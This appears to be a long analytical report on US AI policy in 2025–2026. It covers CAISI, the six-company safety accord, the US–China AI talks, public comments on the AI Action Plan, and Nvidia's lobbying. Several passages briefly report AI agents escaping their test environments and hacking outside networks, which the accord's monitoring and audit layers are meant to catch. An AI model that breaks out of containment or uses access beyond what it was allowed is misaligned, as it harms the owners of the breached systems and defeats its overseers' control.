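One explanation for CAISI's reduced role is that agencies with more expertise took over the work. The Republican senator Ted Budd called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" in a letter asking the White House to let it and CAISI work together (Budd, 2026). The NSA presumably knows more than CAISI about how foreign hackers operate. But CAISI was still part of the government's work on AI security. In October, CAISI, the NSA and the government's cyber-defence agency published joint guidance on AI agents that escape control during training or testing (described in National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, 2026).

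However, expertise in hacking does not imply expertise in biology or chemistry, and the June order's threshold depends only on cyber abilities. Some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Nobody outside the government can compare the NSA's tests with CAISI's, so the claim that the NSA does the work better is based on the NSA's reputation.

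A need for secrecy doesn't explain the halt well either. On 17 July, five weeks after reports of the halt, CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment. The full text includes scores on the test of building attacks for Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials in the spring. If the government was willing to publish those scores, it could probably publish similar ones for other American models.

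Critics also overstate their case when they say the administration silenced the only public check. CAISI released two reports in July and the joint guidance in October, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped publishing its research. Khanna objected that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese censorship. The July reports had none, but neither did the May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the June instruction cannot be what first removed them. The UK institute and private evaluators publish findings as well, although companies can restrict or end their access to models.

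The evidence better fits a narrower explanation, that security officials wanted control over what the government says about American models but were willing to let CAISI report on Chinese ones. The reason may be political, since most of its reports on Chinese models favour the United States. But there is also an innocent explanation, since anyone can download an open Chinese model, while an unreleased American model contains a company's secrets.

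Publishing the test results would settle several questions. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model only days before Commerce forced it offline in June. If CAISI found a serious danger, officials had better grounds than Anthropic claimed, but if it found little, they overrode or ignored their own experts. The results would also show whether CAISI's 40 or more assessments led developers to fix dangerous flaws or missed them. Outsiders would also need to see the original findings to tell whether White House staff had softened any of them.

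Khanna asked Lutnick to explain the halt and the departures by 1 September. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote that Commerce had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her party will control the committee from January and will then be able to subpoena the records.

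## Company pledges and agreements with other governments

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI argued that frontier AI development should slow down. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But at the end of the month OpenAI launched products designed to let AI work more independently. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

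Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). On 26 September he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, and six of them signed a safety pledge. The pledge was consistent with his position because it committed the companies to checking their models but did not require them to slow development. Its value depends on whether the companies keep it, and in early December 2026 its first deadlines were still weeks away.

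### What six companies signed

The September 2026 accord is one page long. Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. They promised four layers of control over their frontier models. On 3 December the White House announced dates for each layer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them.

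| Layer | What each company promised | Date announced in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and in use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from getting into computer systems unintentionally | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
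| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the team and the auditor | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

If an AI agent breaks out of a test and into another company's network, the monitoring should detect the break-in, and the internal team should find out which control failed and repair it. The auditor then checks the repair, and the board committee makes sure that managers don't ignore the auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed such break-ins before the signing. The accord's specific promise about hacking suggests that these incidents shaped it, whoever drafted it.

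The companies face no penalty for breaking any of these promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common auditor or testing method. Each company therefore chooses and pays its own auditor, and none has promised to publish what the auditor finds. The December timetable also requires the companies to hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for those auditors to check.

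Trump called the accord "morally binding". Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The accord states that turning its four layers into law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, already contains many of the same ideas.

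The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft may not object to outside checks, since it had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models before release. But the accord was meant to cover companies that deploy frontier models as well as those that train them, and Microsoft and Amazon sell other developers' models to many businesses.

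The signatories also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards". Crowell & Moring warns that this may create antitrust problems, because competitors who set limits together can look like a cartel. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to "pace" development. A president's signature does not exempt companies from antitrust law, so a chief executive who wants to slow development only if rivals do too has a legal problem as well as a commercial one.

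### Whether securities law would enforce the accord

Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that some officials think the accord has more force than its critics believe. They include Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office and helps lead Trump's AI task force. These officials believe that outside audits and reports to boards carry consequences under securities law severe enough to rival ordinary government oversight.

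Securities law doesn't require a company's products to be safe. It forbids the company to mislead investors about anything that a reasonable investor would consider important. The officials' argument presumably works like this:

1. An auditor tells the board in writing that the company's agents can escape from their test environment.
2. The company keeps assuring investors that its controls work.
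3. An agent breaks into a hospital's network, the news gets out and the share price falls.
4. Investors sue for their losses. They would normally struggle to prove that executives knew the assurances were false, but the auditor's report supplies the proof.

Directors also have a legal reason to read such reports. Under Delaware law, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore warnings about a central risk to the business, though they seldom win.

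The argument is sound within limits, but "rival" is too strong. Securities law compensates investors, so the hospital in the example gets nothing from it. A company can also protect itself by disclosing the danger. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and an investor who bought after reading that could hardly claim not to have been warned. OpenAI has put off its public share sale, so it does not have to file the regular public reports that listed companies do. The ban on fraud still covers its private share sales, but outsiders have fewer statements to check.

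Liability may even make the audits worse, because a company's lawyers have a reason to give the auditor a narrow task if a damning report can be used in court. Enron's collapse in 2001 showed a related weakness in financial auditing, as the company had both an outside auditor and an audit committee. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors. The accord has no equivalent, although California passed laws in autumn 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors.

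The FTC could enforce the promises more directly. It has long treated broken public promises, such as false privacy policies, as deception. It can bring such cases against private companies too. It would have to show that the promise misled consumers, and its chairman would have to want to bring the case.

### How companies kept their promises of 2023

Biden's White House had also relied on pledges. Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included letting outsiders test their models for dangers, protecting their model weights and reporting what their models could do. Trump revoked Biden's AI order but not these commitments, so they still apply to five of the six companies that signed the accord. The sixth, xAI, never made them.

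Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

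The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple, which had joined last, 13%. The five companies that later signed Trump's accord averaged about 71%, well above the rest.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. That is a serious gap if they really lack the protection, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without its safeguards. The companies also did poorly on empowering a trust and safety team, the measure closest to one of the accord's layers. Only Google and Inflection got credit for it, and OpenAI did not, despite its high total.

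These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. The companies had not promised to publish anything, except under the commitment on public reporting. The scoring was generous in other respects. Fourteen companies got full marks on labelling AI-made images and sound, in many cases because they didn't make models that produce either.

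It is also unclear whether the pledges changed what companies did. The first seven signers averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, those companies were already doing part of what they pledged. The same may be true of the accord's first two layers, since many developers already had internal safety teams. The outside auditor is probably the layer most likely to change what a company does.

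The researchers blamed much of the uncertainty on the 2023 commitments themselves, which were often vague and included no way to monitor compliance. They recommended precise promises that the public can verify, for example through a report six months after signing. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because an outside auditor is supposed to check compliance. But the auditor reports to the company's board, so the public may know no more about compliance in 2027 than it did in 2024.

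### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Kupor, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force is separate from the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, which handles lawsuits.

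Trump told the four officials to coordinate federal AI policy and consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The last of the accord's deadlines is one day earlier, so they can report whether companies have hired auditors but probably not what the auditors have found.

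The force has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It cannot make rules, demand documents or fine anyone. But its leaders have considerable power in their own jobs. Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over agents that escaped from their test environments. A company may therefore take the force's requests more seriously, but it may also say less, because Ferguson would hear anything it admitted while he was investigating it. Anthropic has a further reason for caution, since Michael wrote the memo that justified the company's designation as a supply-chain risk.

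Kupor defends the lack of new legislation by arguing that fixed rules would soon be obsolete and could have unintended consequences. This is a good objection to writing technical thresholds into a statute, but a weaker one to a duty to report serious incidents, which would not go out of date when models improve. Congress could also leave the technical details to an agency. Kupor himself suggested that the force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies.

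The administration's AI task force has had one modest success. The companies signed the accord without a timetable, but two months later members of the task force met with all six companies and announced the December and January deadlines.

### "Super intelligence" as the official word for AI

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order requiring agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not old contracts or regulations. Agencies also may not "acknowledge" the old term where the order applies.

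The order doesn't change what any law covers, because Trump defined the new term as everything that already counts as AI under federal law. He gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November to propose a definition for Congress to enact. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53% preferred the term "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but most of what the government now calls SI does not fit that description. Under the new usage, readers may think an official promise about the risks of "super intelligence" is only about future machines when it also covers ordinary chatbots.

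### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September, a few days before the accord. They set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange by November, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

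Such a channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's systems. Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for an attack, and a prompt warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents would require a warning or what should happen next. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a technical accident could still be mistaken for an attack.

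Trump ruled out closer cooperation at the time ("I'm not looking to open it up") because he thought the United States was leading by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 had implied a lead of only about six months.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). China's public summary of the two countries' dialogue did not mention testing.

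The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Such an agreement would go further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also close to one of the two restrictions that Anthropic had refused to drop from its Pentagon contract nine months earlier, although the word "major" could still allow autonomous weapons in smaller operations.

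The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. The governments had differed over wording before. The White House announced in September that both leaders would say "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Until the two sides publish a common text, Bessent's version is better evidence of what Washington wanted from the meeting than of what Beijing accepted.

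Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. His tone had changed since September, when he was promising not to slow down. Since then, a run of technology outages had led him to replace the National Cyber Director, and his party had lost the midterm elections. Either the outages or the election loss may have influenced him more than anything Xi said in Shenzhen.

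### Declarations without the United States

The administration has been less willing to join agreements among many countries. In February 2025 it refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, which about 60 countries, including China, signed. Britain also refused, so declining to sign did not necessarily mean opposing AI safety. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

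The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, is a partial exception. Its members adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The United States joined a G7 leaders' statement on AI in June 2025, but that statement was mostly about helping businesses and public services use AI. Trump's government could endorse it without accepting any limit on American developers.

In May 2026 the European Union ratified the Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI, which requires its members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. The Biden administration had signed the treaty in September 2024, but it does not bind the United States until the country ratifies it.

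## What companies and campaigners asked for, compared with what they got

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what the AI Action Plan should contain. It had already decided on the general direction, since it announced that the plan would "prevent unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hindering private sector innovation". Comments closed on 15 March, and in April the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 of them. Officials were free to ignore the comments because the plan was only advice.

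### What text analysis found in the comments

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort all 10,068 comments. The model identified each comment's sender and chose the two best-fitting of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" (build fast and regulate little) or "safety advocate" (prevent catastrophes first). It flagged 485 comments to discard as unserious, off-topic or vague. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". The researchers also read 45 submissions closely.

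Researchers found that companies agreed on American leadership and light regulation but disagreed about open models and safety. Advocacy groups wanted enforceable protections, such as bias audits and ways for people to challenge automated decisions.

The sorting of the comments is less reliable than the reading of them. "Civil society" included private individuals, PepsiCo and technology trade associations, which have little in common. In a trial, Gemini and a second model agreed about 85% of the time when classifying outlooks, but two models can make the same mistake. The filter also removed a comment that AI "has no place in the future of America", even though that is a policy opinion, so the results may understate opposition to AI.

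*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the comments with the finished plan using topic modelling, in which a program finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The plan's topics mostly matched the private sector's concerns, and individuals' worries about how AI would affect their lives got less space. However, a match in topics doesn't show that the plan adopted what a commenter asked for. Nvidia and Anthropic both wrote about chip exports but wanted opposite things, so a plan that discusses chip exports would match both companies' comments.

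If their comments elsewhere are a guide, companies did not get this result by supplying better evidence. Across 40 federal consultations on AI, Tran and colleagues found that university comments contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and civil society comments contained 2.3 times as many.

### What the submissions asked for

**State laws.** OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies that volunteered for federal testing be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. It conceded in a footnote that only Congress could grant this exemption. Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the government should punish people who do harm with AI instead of regulating "the math that an engineer uses". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), by contrast,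 pointed to the work states were already doing on fairness. Anthropic did not mention state laws in March, but in July it called a ten-year ban on them "too blunt an instrument".

OpenAI warned that without a right to train on copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". Meta wanted Trump to declare such training fair use by executive order, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Ben Stiller, Cynthia Erivo and more than 400 other Hollywood figures replied that companies could negotiate licences instead. Most individual commenters seem to have sided with Hollywood, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that nearly all of the more than 9,000 were worried about copyright.

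**Chip exports.** Anthropic (2025) asked the government to control exports of Nvidia's H20 chip and tighten Biden's diffusion rule. The rule let buyers in many countries order up to 1,700 H100 chips without review, which Anthropic thought would help smugglers. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers of countries but move more countries into the top tier and remove that tier's caps. Google asked for "balanced" controls, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Nvidia wanted the rule scrapped, and later called it "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction", as Gizmodo reported.

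OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted the government to keep a testing body. OpenAI insisted that participation be "purely voluntary", while Anthropic thought developers should have to test their models if evidence of critical national-security risks emerged.

On energy, Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and OpenAI asked for tax credits, new transmission lines and exemptions from environmental review.

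**Open-weight models.** Meta, IBM and an industry coalition called the AI Alliance opposed export controls on open models. OpenAI said the United States needed both open and closed models. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on "certain model weights".

Safety groups adapted their requests to the new administration. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) quoted Trump's order and promised "pragmatic, actionable policies". It wanted powerful systems to be reliable and "stay under human control". Labour's requests are harder to trace, because none of the 45 submissions that Carvão and colleagues read closely came from a union. Individual commenters did raise fears of job losses, and the measures in the plan to address them were mostly training and education, which Amazon and Google had also requested.

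### Nine requests and their outcomes

| Request | Who asked | Who opposed | Trump or his party in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | EFF and other advocacy groups | No stated position | White House has sought it since 2025; Congress has not passed it |
| Declare AI training fair use | OpenAI, Meta | Hollywood figures, most individuals | No stated position | Not in the plan; White House later agreed but deferred to the courts |
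| Control the H20 chip | Anthropic | Nvidia | Chip controls in Trump's first term, but no position on the H20 | Controlled in April 2025, allowed again from July |
| Keep the diffusion rule in some form | OpenAI (looser), Anthropic (tighter) | Nvidia | The rule did not exist yet | Dropped in May 2025 |
| Keep a federal testing body | OpenAI, Anthropic | No large developer | Promised to repeal Biden's AI order | Kept under a new name |
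| More power and faster permits | Nearly all large companies | Some individuals, on environmental grounds | In favour | Adopted |
| No export controls on open models | Meta, IBM, AI Alliance | Anthropic, for certain weights | Vance, then a senator, favoured open models | Adopted |
| Guardrails for high-risk uses | Many organisations | Andreessen Horowitz | Against Biden's version | Not adopted |
| Remove "woke" bias from AI | A few organisations | Civil rights groups wanted bias audits instead | In favour | Adopted for federal purchases |

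The industry's apparent success in the energy row is poor evidence of influence, because Trump had campaigned on energy production and nearly every large company wanted more of it. The plan's omission of solar and wind farms, which OpenAI had listed among the projects that needed faster permits, is more useful evidence. Officials took only the part of the industry's request that the party already wanted.

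### Where large companies disagreed

Nvidia and Anthropic both appealed to Trump's record. Anthropic credited his first administration with starting the chip restrictions on China, while Nvidia credited it with "fostering an environment where U.S. industry could compete", in a January 2025 statement reproduced in OODA Loop's *NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration’s Misguided ‘AI Diffusion’ Rule*. Both claims had some merit, so nobody could predict from his first term which company he would side with.

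Neither Nvidia nor Anthropic consistently got its way. The administration banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, against Nvidia's wishes, then later allowed them again, against Anthropic's. It also ended the diffusion rule, which Anthropic had wanted to keep. Trade talks with China explain the changes on the H20 better than either company's submission does. The diffusion rule was also at a disadvantage because the Biden administration had issued it.

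In November 2026, the Commerce Department did address Anthropic's worry about chips leaking through third countries, when it began requiring licences to export them to several countries in South-East Asia. By then Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon in court for eight months, so officials probably weren't doing the company a favour, though they may have found its argument convincing.

On open models, Meta prevailed over Anthropic. Vance already shared Meta's view, and the success of DeepSeek's open model in January 2025 had given officials a reason to want American alternatives. Meta's submission may have had some effect, but it wasn't necessary for the result.

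The White House's support for overriding state AI laws is the strongest evidence that the industry as a whole influenced policy. Neither Trump nor his party had campaigned on it, and within months of the submissions the White House was backing a ten-year ban. However, so many companies asked for state laws to be overridden that it is impossible to tell from the submissions which of them mattered. Officials may also have been reacting, like the companies, to the number of AI bills in the states, which OpenAI put at 781 by March 2025. And the plan's methods, which included restricting grants and asking the Federal Communications Commission to review state laws, do not come from OpenAI's proposal. The IAPP called it a surprise that the plan involved independent agencies.

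The closest resemblance in wording is on testing. OpenAI had suggested "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" as a single "front door" to the government, which would also check foreign models for back doors. Commerce later described the renamed institute as industry's main point of contact with the government, and under the plan it was to look for back doors in adversaries' models. The similarity may reflect OpenAI's influence, but it is weaker evidence than a copied figure or an odd phrase would be, because back doors are an ordinary security concern and Anthropic had also asked the government to test foreign models.

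### Requests the White House ignored

The IAPP compared the plan with the 755 comments from organisations and found that it omitted three common requests: guidance on copyright, a national privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses. An administration that had promised to deregulate could be expected to leave out guardrails. The omission of copyright guidance is more informative because it disappointed both sides.

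At the launch of the plan, Trump agreed with the companies that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation, but he did not issue the executive order Meta wanted. The March 2026 legislative framework left the courts to decide whether AI training infringes copyright. *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II* quotes the White House as adding that it believes training "does not violate copyright laws". The White House thus shared the companies' view, whether or not they had persuaded it, but did not take the action they had asked for. Creators did worse, although their lawsuits could continue because the framework deferred to judges. Far more commenters sided with the creators, so officials clearly did not base their position on the number of comments.

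Few organisations had asked for a policy against "woke AI", but officials made it a priority and issued a separate executive order on it. The policy is easier to trace to Trump's 2024 platform, which complained that Biden's AI order "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". This is good evidence that the administration brought its own agenda to the plan rather than just collecting the industry's requests.

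### What the texts leave out

A company's own submission may not contain everything it wants. Anthropic's did not mention copyright, but the company belonged to AI Progress (2025), a coalition that also included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The coalition asked policymakers to affirm that training is fair use, to reject a compulsory licensing scheme and to stop governments from forcing companies to disclose their training data. Requests made in meetings or by telephone leave even less of a record.

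Officials could also have copied a submission without anyone knowing. OpenAI and AI Progress both included a notice that the government may reuse their text "without attribution", so a missing credit does not prove that a submission went unused.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate how closely a policy matches what they asked for. When the plan came out, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's submission. One of Anthropic's examples is having the budget office address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles", which repeats its March request word for word. Some of the resemblance may come from Anthropic's summary rather than the plan itself.

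The administration can also influence the submissions it receives. OpenAI opened its letter with quotations from Trump and Vance, and Anthropic presented its worries about dangerous models as matters of national security. In March 2025, Platformer predicted from officials' public statements that technology companies would get much of what they asked for and that Hollywood probably would not. Companies could make the same prediction and ask for what they expected to get.

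Finally, some officials had worked for firms that submitted comments. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had worked at Scale AI. They could have known what their former colleagues wanted without reading the submissions. Drafts of the plan from before and after the March comment deadline might show what the comments changed, but the White House has not published any.

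## What insiders say about who persuaded the president

Company submissions show what executives were willing to put in writing, but several of Trump's AI decisions followed a phone call or a private meeting. Most of what outsiders know about those conversations comes from officials and executives who spoke to reporters anonymously. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is an exception because he had to answer Congress's questions about Trump under oath in December 2026.

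### Two camps and the people who fit neither

Two long accounts from September 2026 describe roughly the same split among the people trying to persuade Trump. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as the officials who often wanted more scrutiny of AI companies. It says David Sacks, Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg urged Trump to keep a light touch. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, adds science adviser Michael Kratsios to Sacks's side. In October, Curi added Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, who was wary of slowing development or shielding the largest developers from competition.

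The division began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. A senior official called the model a "red flashing light" inside the administration. Bessent feared that AI-led attacks could severely disrupt the banking system, and he summoned Wall Street leaders to hear their concerns. Wiles had seldom worked on AI policy before, but she took Bessent's concerns seriously. Sacks argued that almost any guardrails would concentrate power in a few large companies and help China catch up. He also thought existing liability law gave companies enough reason to prevent harm.

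| Person | Reported position | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Light touch | Signed the 2025 plan that recommended testing frontier models |
| Michael Kratsios | Light touch | His office helped ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
| Emil Michael | Light touch | Wrote the memo that justified blacklisting Anthropic |
| Sriram Krishnan | Close to Sacks | Planned to leave by the end of June 2026 |
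| Ryan Baasch | Close to Sacks | Best known for work on state laws, not model testing |
| Scott Bessent | More scrutiny | Thought Cairncross lacked urgency |
| Susie Wiles | More scrutiny | Came to the subject late |
| Sean Cairncross | More scrutiny | Thought the Treasury had become too involved; Trump replaced him in November |
| Howard Lutnick | Neither camp | Favoured chip sales to China but forced Anthropic's models offline |
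| JD Vance | Neither camp | Considered compelling companies to disclose information, but distrusts their requests for regulation |
| Jay Clayton | No reported side | Has coordinated AI policy since October 2026 |

In 2025 Sacks and Krishnan were the main architects of the administration's AI policy, and they faced no organised opposition inside the White House. By June 2026 Sacks had left his original post and Krishnan was about to go. Axios reported that Baasch was "carrying the torch" for them. On the other side, Bessent and Cairncross were quarrelling over who should lead the response to Mythos. Clayton's job since October has been to bring the factions together.

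Almost all of these accounts come from anonymous sources, and a White House spokesperson insists that the president's whole team is "working closely together". Scott Kupor, who helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, came close to confirming the division on the record when he told Curi that "people have different views and that's totally fine".

The labels describe people's views on regulating frontier models and are a poor guide to their other views or actions. Michael opposes new regulation but helped impose one of the harshest penalties the government has used against an AI company. Lutnick's position on China was close to Huang's, and in June he took a stricter position on Anthropic than Bessent did.

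### Jensen Huang and the chip decisions

Huang's early efforts to win Trump over did not protect his sales to China. In spring 2025 he met Trump at a dinner that cost $1 million a head at Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida club, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Nvidia CEO meets with Chinese trade officials in Beijing* (2025). In April the administration began to require a licence for the H20. It privately told Nvidia about the requirement on 9 April. Nvidia promised on 14 April to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure, and disclosed the requirement the next day. Since Nvidia already knew about the requirement when it made the promise, the promise looks like the start of a campaign to reverse it.

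In July Huang met Trump in the Oval Office. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*, from The New York Times, cites two people familiar with the meeting who said Huang called it a grave mistake to leave the Chinese market to local companies. Within days the administration allowed H20 sales again. *With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out*, another Journal report, published in Mint, credits Huang's argument and the $500 billion promise for the reversal.

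Lutnick instead tied the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and also told CNBC that the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest product, according to Sims in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*. Mint reports that Beijing reciprocated by allowing a $35 billion deal between makers of chip-design software, which is evidence of a trade bargain. But a bargain with China does not explain why Trump was willing to include the H20 in it three months after blocking the chip. The trade talks probably gave him the opportunity, and Huang probably helped convince him that the US would give up little.

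In August 2025 Trump told a news conference that he had asked Huang for a share of the revenue: "If I'm going to do that, I want you to pay us something". He wanted 20%, Huang offered 15%, and Trump accepted. Mint reports that Trump made the proposal before White House technology staff had vetted it.

A few months later, Huang's access to Trump was not enough to win approval for selling China a weakened version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's most advanced line of chips. Trump had said he was open to the idea, but before he met Xi Jinping that autumn, his senior advisers almost unanimously told him not to raise the subject, and he didn't, according to Yeniçağ's *ABD'den Çin'e veto! Nvidia'nın en gelişmiş çipini satmayacaklar*, a Turkish report that cites the Journal. Bessent said afterwards that exports might be justifiable in one or two years if the chips were clearly worse than those American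 companies were using.

Trump approved H200 sales to China about a month later. Blackwell had already overtaken the H200, so the decision looks like a compromise between Huang and the advisers. Huang confirmed to reporters that he had discussed export controls with Trump on 3 December, five days before the announcement. The same day he said Nvidia could not sell China degraded chips because "they won't accept that", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). The H200 was a standard product, not a version weakened for China. Lutnick then told CNBC that Trump and Huang had discussed it "more than a dozen times". He described Huang's main argument as keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*.

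A year later, Huang told Congress that Trump had first asked for 50% of the proceeds from the H200, that he had proposed 15% in response, and that they had settled on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang called the chance to sell in China "a big gift" for Nvidia.

This is unusually good evidence, because a participant described his negotiation with the president under oath, and the figure he gave is the one Trump announced. It establishes that Huang influenced the government's share, but it is less conclusive about whether he influenced the decision to allow the sales at all. Huang testified that Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States", which could mean that Huang had convinced him or that he already wanted the money. A trade bargain explains the H200 decision less well than the H20 one, since China gave no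 known concession in return for the H200 and then turned most of the chips away. The best remaining explanation is that Huang personally persuaded Trump, who liked the idea of taking a cut.

Democrats suspect another motive, because in October 2025 Nvidia had pledged $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. Huang testified that the gift and the decision were unrelated. IBTimes UK's *Trump's China Chip Deal With NVIDIA Faces Scrutiny Over $25 Million Donation* notes that no public evidence shows the gift was made in exchange for the decision.

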